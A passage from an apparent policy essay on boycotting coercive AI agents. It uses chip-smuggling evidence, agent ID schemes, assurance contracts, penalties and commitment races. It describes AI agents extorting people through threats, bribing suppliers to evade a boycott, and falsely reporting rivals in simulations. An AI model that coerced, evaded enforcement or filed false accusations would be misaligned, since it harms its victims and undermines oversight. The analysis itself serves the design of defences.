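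Trade records separately suggest that exporters hid where servers were going. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Here the sign is extra arrivals, whereas for Armenia and Kyrgyzstan missing arrivals were the sign that goods had stayed in Russia. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found much smaller amounts in public documents. It traced 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, and at least 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought inside larger contracts. C4ADS thinks these counts almost certainly understate the trade.

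Epoch's figures imply that China had acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents legally or from its own factories, out of some 22 million in the world. The share of blocked trade that leaked depends on how many chips China would have bought without the controls. If China would have had a tenth of the world's total, the controls blocked about 1 million chips and smuggling replaced two thirds of them. If it would have had a fifth, the controls blocked 3.2 million and smuggling replaced a fifth of them.

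The smuggled chips were also expensive. They could cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI, and buyers would hardly pay that if Huawei's chips were plentiful and did the same job. This suggests that $\sigma$ is fairly low for chips and that a boycott would hurt more there than among software providers. Epoch AI also estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. That share had been falling, partly because American companies were spending enormous sums and partly because China itself restricted imports of one of Nvidia's chips.

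The United States weakened its own controls too. It required licences for that chip in April 2025 and dropped the restriction in July. Chinese customers can also generally rent computers in other countries legally, and the smuggling estimates don't include these rentals. A coalition of companies would face the same temptation to make exceptions for a large customer.

Chips are harder to move secretly than software, they come from few factories, and the United States can jail people who smuggle them. A boycott of models or agents' services would probably leak more than chip controls do. China needed hundreds of thousands of chips, but a single operator might need a few dozen, about as many as the universities bought.

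### Proof and conditional promises

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes systems that would make a boycott easier to run than an embargo. An agent would carry an ID that could link it to the person or firm responsible for it and to any sub-agents it creates. It could also carry certificates stating, for instance, which tools it can use or how closely people supervise it. Other agents could check these before every deal, much as web browsers warn about insecure sites. A program can check a digital signature in a fraction of a second, whereas customs officers couldn't tell Rhodesian ferrochrome from South African.

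Such records would work well against the target that changes its name if most suppliers insisted on seeing an ID. An agent without one could still deal with anybody who didn't ask. Certificates also need an honest issuer. Chan and colleagues describe a company that often failed to check websites' privacy policies as it claimed to, and the sites it certified were less trustworthy than others. They also warn that linking agents to people threatens anonymity, which whistleblowers depend on.

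A coalition can check who the target is more easily than it can check that members are refusing to deal with it. To catch rule-breakers, the coalition needs to know whether a supplier has dealt with the target. Chan and colleagues give this as an example of something that may be impractical or invasive to certify, because it could require inspecting the supplier's logs.

Agents could also promise to refuse to supply the target on condition that others do. Suppose that 100 equal suppliers could serve the target and that the boycott works if 93 refuse. Each loses 2 in profit by refusing and gains 5 if the boycott works, because it might have been the next victim. A supplier that refuses alone loses 2. Under an assurance contract, each supplier signs a promise that takes effect only if at least 93 sign. If too few sign, nobody loses anything. If exactly 93 sign, the contract would fail without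 any one of them, so each gains 3 by signing and would gain nothing by holding out. Software that carries out the promise automatically would also prevent the kind of backsliding that ended the grain embargo.

The target can try to stop the contract from taking effect by bribing suppliers not to sign. It needs to keep only eight of the 100 from signing, and each gives up at most 3 by refusing, so bribes totaling slightly more than 24 should be enough. If its threats bring in 30, it still makes a profit. It may need to pay much less, because a supplier that expects the contract to fail anyway will take almost any bribe. A contract that needed only 65 signatures would be safer, since the target would have to bribe 36 suppliers.

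### Exclusion, compensation and secondary penalties

Remedies from earlier embargoes work differently on agents. A modern version of the Hansa's exclusion would be a register of agents in good standing, whose members refuse to deal with the target or anyone they catch supplying it. Suppose an operator earns $200,000 a year from registered customers, the target offers it $20,000, and the penalty for supplying the target is a year's expulsion. The operator would lose money on average by accepting if its chance of being caught were above 10%. But it could set up a second agent to serve the target, and expulsion would then cost it only that agent's income. Exclusion therefore depends on IDs that link all of an operator's agents to one legal owner. Even then, the Hansa's experience with Bremen suggests that a supplier with enough customers elsewhere could withstand expulsion.

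Paying suppliers to refuse a coercive agent could become expensive because the agent can bribe them. If the agent spends $100,000 a month and suppliers keep a tenth of that as profit, refusing costs them only $10,000 a month in total, far less than Iraq's neighbours lost. But an agent that gains $30,000 a month from its threats could offer nearly all of it to a single supplier. Because the coalition doesn't know which one, it would have to match the offer for every possible supplier, which would cost about $1.5 million a month for 50 suppliers. The coalition could instead reward only suppliers that report an offer and turn it down, though some would then report offers nobody had made.

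Compensation from the target might work better, as it may have done for the medieval guilds. An operator whose agent can't withdraw a threat can still shut the agent down, repay the victims and rejoin the market with a new one. If the coalition catches only half of the offenders, the repayment has to be at least twice the gain, because a coercer that repaid only what it took would still come out ahead on average. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe et al., 2020) describes reputation as a kind of collateral that agents can put up for good behaviour. A cash deposit held by a third party would do the same for an agent that has no reputation yet, and its operator couldn't escape the penalty by retiring the agent.

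Secondary penalties have the best prospects because outsiders have little to gain from the target. A cloud company that must choose between one agent's business and its supply of Nvidia chips will drop the agent. Fortune (2025) reports that the United States asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country, and that Malaysia set up a task force and planned tighter rules. Malaysia had reason to cooperate because it wants to become a hub for chips and data centres. Billions of dollars of servers seem to have gone through to China anyway, although much of this may have happened before the new rules. Secondary penalties also can't stop the target from using a model it has already downloaded or computers it owns.

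Someone hopeful about boycotts can accept these limits and still argue that most coercion would not be worthwhile. An agent that relies on a leading closed model and a large cloud company can lose both within minutes. If it tries to switch, it has to find suppliers that will accept a customer without an ID and risk losing their own supply of chips. Victims that refuse some demands reduce the gain from coercion, and courts deal with many of the operators who are left. A boycott then has to stop only threats of modest value, for which participation of 60% or 75% may be enough. Five companies and one government could provide most of that participation.

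Sceptics argue that the most dangerous agents will have prepared for a boycott. Anyone who plans to live by threats can download a model, buy a few machines and register several names before making the first demand, as Rhodesia stocked up on petrol before declaring independence. The boycott would then deter only careless and small-time coercers. This seems right for a well-funded operator with its own computers, but it is less clear how many agents will be in that position, since most operators rent what they use.

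### When the boycott is itself a threat

A promise to cut off any agent that makes certain demands is also a commitment to carry out a threat. The boycotters make it to change what someone else does, and they lose trade by carrying it out. Whether the boycott is a defence or another kind of bullying depends on what they count as coercion, and they may disagree about that.

Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each decide, quite early on, to punish anyone who bullies them, and that end up in all-out war because they define bullying differently. One regards any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Both are respectable definitions of a fair deal. For example, two agents might have to share ten hours of computer time, of which A could use all ten and B only five. The Nash solution picks the split with the largest product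 of the two gains, which is five hours each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could use, which is 6.7 hours for A and 3.3 for B. If A follows the second rule and B the first, A will ask for 6.7 hours in good faith and B will regard the demand as bullying.

If two agents each judged the other coercive, and each belonged to a coalition that shared its definition of coercion, the two coalitions would boycott each other. Rules that punish outsiders for dealing with a target can spread the damage much further. Suppose every agent trades with 20 others, and a coalition cuts off the target, its trading partners, and their trading partners. One accusation could then exclude up to 400 agents besides the target, since each of its 20 partners has 19 others. If the accusation is false, nearly all of them have done nothing wrong. In Ye and Steinhardt's simulations,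 agents with bad training filed false reports to get rid of competitors.

The companies best placed to run a boycott also have the most to gain from misusing it. If a few large developers and cloud companies can jointly cut off an agent for coercion, they can also cut off a cheaper rival and call its prices a threat. The haulage agent's undercutting would look much like ordinary competition to anyone who hadn't seen its instructions. The merchant guilds used their power both to stop members trading with abusive rulers and to keep other traders out. Partly for this reason, competition law in many countries restricts agreements between rivals not to serve a customer, so an AI boycott might need government permission.

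The coalition could make abuse less likely by limiting its definition of coercion to threats that the agent would lose money by carrying out, leaving the decision to a judge who doesn't compete with the accused, and ending the boycott once the operator has compensated the victims. Each of these safeguards makes the boycott slower and gives the target more time to find other suppliers.

Agents can also limit the harm when their ideas of fairness differ only slightly. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally claimed that artificial superintelligence (ASI) could avoid the races altogether. Its author found a potentially fatal flaw within days, and now hopes only that the method would stop a small overlap between two commitments from ending in disaster. An agent can limit the harm by refusing a request it thinks unfair only some of the time. In the example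 of the computer time, B could accept A's request for 6.7 hours slightly less than three times in four. A would then expect slightly less than the five hours that B thinks fair, so it would gain nothing by insisting. The two would lose about a quarter of their deals, but neither would have to punish the other.
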